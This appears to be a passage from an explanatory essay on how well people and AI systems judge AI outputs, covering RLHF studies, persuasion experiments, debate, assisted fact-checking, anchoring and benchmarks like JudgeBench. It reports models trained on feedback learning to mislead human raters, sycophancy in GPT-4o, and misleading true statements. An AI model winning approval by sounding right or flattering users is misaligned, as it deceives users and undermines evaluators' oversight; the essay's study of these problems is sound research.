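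Speed can hinder this kind of judgement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think such a rush would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

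### Convincing and wrong

Few subjects have a tool like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A person judging a legal memo or a medical explanation has to assess its argument, and a convincing argument can support a wrong answer.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong outputs harder for people to catch. They trained small language models with automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41% before training.

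Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they consider major bugs in the training. The model received only the beginning of each story, usually too little to answer the question, and the program that rewarded it received none of the story. The model could therefore earn rewards only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one experiment, correctness rose along with the reward. Wen and colleagues replied that shortened texts are common in practice and that real assessors can't check long documents either.

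The original study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study's tests with people, and those tests still show that a model's arguments can fool readers who have only three minutes. More time would probably have helped, since the study's correct answers came from small groups who had read the same stories without a time limit.

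There is better evidence that persuasion itself misleads people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz either alone or while a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence their answers. Those working alone got about 70% right. Accuracy fell to 62% when humans argued for wrong answers, and fell further when Claude did. When arguing for right answers, Claude also raised accuracy more than the humans did. How convincing an argument seemed was therefore a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

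A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements on a test that simulated a marketplace. The study did not measure whether anyone believed the answers, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's experience with the sycophantic GPT-4o, which users had rated well.

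Hearing an opposing argument can protect people from being misled by an AI adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI. Among people who began with mainstream beliefs, a single AI adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while a debate between two AIs raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. People who began sceptical responded similarly to both, so the advantage of debate may depend on who is judging.

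### Help from a model, and its price

In assisted assessment, a model helps a person judge an output by pointing out faults, gathering evidence or proposing a score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most informative experiment, in which people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate.

The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. People instead decided the verdict for the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower.

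| Who decided | Correct on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The combination worked because the AI rater was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, while a majority of people was right on 71.3%. The AI rater was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences. People therefore improved the overall result by judging 15% of the sentences, although they were worse than the AI rater on average.

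The gains are probably slightly overstated. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. Some of the people who saw the evidence had also practised in earlier rounds. When the team later repeated the experiment with practised raters and no assistance, combined accuracy was 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the rise to 91.3%.

Helping people with the doubtful sentences was difficult because seeing the AI rater's verdict can anchor a person's own. Without help, individual raters were right on 71.3% of the doubtful sentences that the AI rater had judged correctly. When they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, this rose to 86%. But on sentences that the AI rater had got wrong, people who saw this material did significantly worse than those working alone. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so showing people all three brought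 no significant gain overall.

Showing people only the search results and quotations worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI rater was right, and it didn't fall when the AI rater was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). A wrong verdict can still come with useful quotations, and people who see only the quotations have to reach their own conclusion. A debate between two versions of the assistant neither misled people nor helped them.

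Even this benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In the later round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing people the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore need to be changed or removed once they have learned the job.

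One suggested remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but committing first doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language, each with two possible answers. Participants first answered alone and were right about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right.

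On average, the probability participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose to 71%, but the researchers had chosen the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Copying its answer every time would therefore have beaten the average participant. People who first read arguments for both answers reached 73%, against 69% for the rest, and they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

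In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could make checking harder, because people who rarely catch an error have less reason to keep looking.

Unlike the three-minute readers, these participants were close to the second limit. They lacked the background a lawyer would have for judging an argument about contract law, and talking to the model gave them an answer but little ability to check it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably added knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

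### Questions that come with answers

Researchers can test a judge without relying on anyone's opinion by using questions with known answers. JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark for LLM judges, uses hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, each answered several times by one model. It keeps pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, according to an answer key or tests run on the code, and the judge has to pick the right one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge gains little by recognising its own style or preferring one model's tone.

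When JudgeBench appeared, GPT-4o did only slightly better on it than guessing, although it had agreed well with people on easier material. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it replies, was correct about three-quarters of the time. Those scores are now out of date, but the method still works whenever someone can supply harder questions with reliable answers.

Answer keys also have limits. A key usually covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still counts as correct. A judge might also do well by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, which doesn't show that it could assess work with no single solution. Some work, such as a summary, an apology or a business plan, has no key. A business plan eventually succeeds or fails, but that can take years, and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

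### Do models now judge better than people?

On some tasks, AI raters clearly do better than typical human raters. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI rater was right 12.6 points more often than a typical person recruited online. But the labels that counted as correct came from other people, whom the researchers describe as high-quality raters. The experiment therefore shows that the AI rater agreed with the high-quality raters more often than the typical online recruit did. It couldn't have shown that the AI rater was better than the high-quality raters.

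To show that, researchers need a standard that doesn't consist of anyone's verdicts. Answer keys are the simplest, provided that people and models judge the same outputs with the same tools and enough time. Proof checkers could supply a key for research mathematics. Referees and models would judge written proofs, and researchers would then check which of those proofs had been successfully translated into formal proofs of the right statement. A failed attempt wouldn't prove an argument wrong, since the error might be in the translation. The clearest evidence would therefore come from correct proofs that a judge had rejected.

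Evaluators can also test judges on errors they have planted themselves. For example, an evaluator takes 100 programs known to work, breaks half of them, and records the faults. The evaluator then counts how many of those faults each judge finds and how many working programs it rejects. As with the deliberately damaged Northern Sámi text, planted faults may be cruder than natural ones, particularly if the people who plant them can only think of faults that people would notice.

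Researchers can also use natural errors to compare human and model judges, because confirming an error is often much easier than finding it. Suppose human referees and a model each read the same 1,000 proofs and name the faulty line in any proof they reject. Independent mathematicians check only those lines and confirm errors in 60 of the proofs the model rejected and 40 of those the referees rejected. The model found more errors, and if it raised no more false alarms than the referees, it was the better judge of these proofs.

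The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faulty proofs both missed. The model found 30 of the referees' 40, or 75%. If it finds the same share of all faulty proofs, there are 60 / 0.75 = 80 in total. The two found 70 between them, so about ten remain. If both tend to notice the same obvious errors, the model's share of all faulty proofs is lower than 75%, and more than ten remain. In either case, the model caught more faulty proofs than the referees did.

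This works only if the people confirming the faults can't be persuaded of faults that don't exist. Anyone can confirm a sign error by redoing the calculation. A claim that a business plan misjudges Italian shoppers may be harder to check, and a persuasive model could then win confirmations the same way it wins approval. The risk is lower if the model is asked for something a person can check without weighing an argument, such as a quotation from a source or an input that makes a program fail.

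None of these methods can show that a model judges what people want better than people do. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate about their own preferences, and expect models to have trouble working out what people want in completely new situations without asking.
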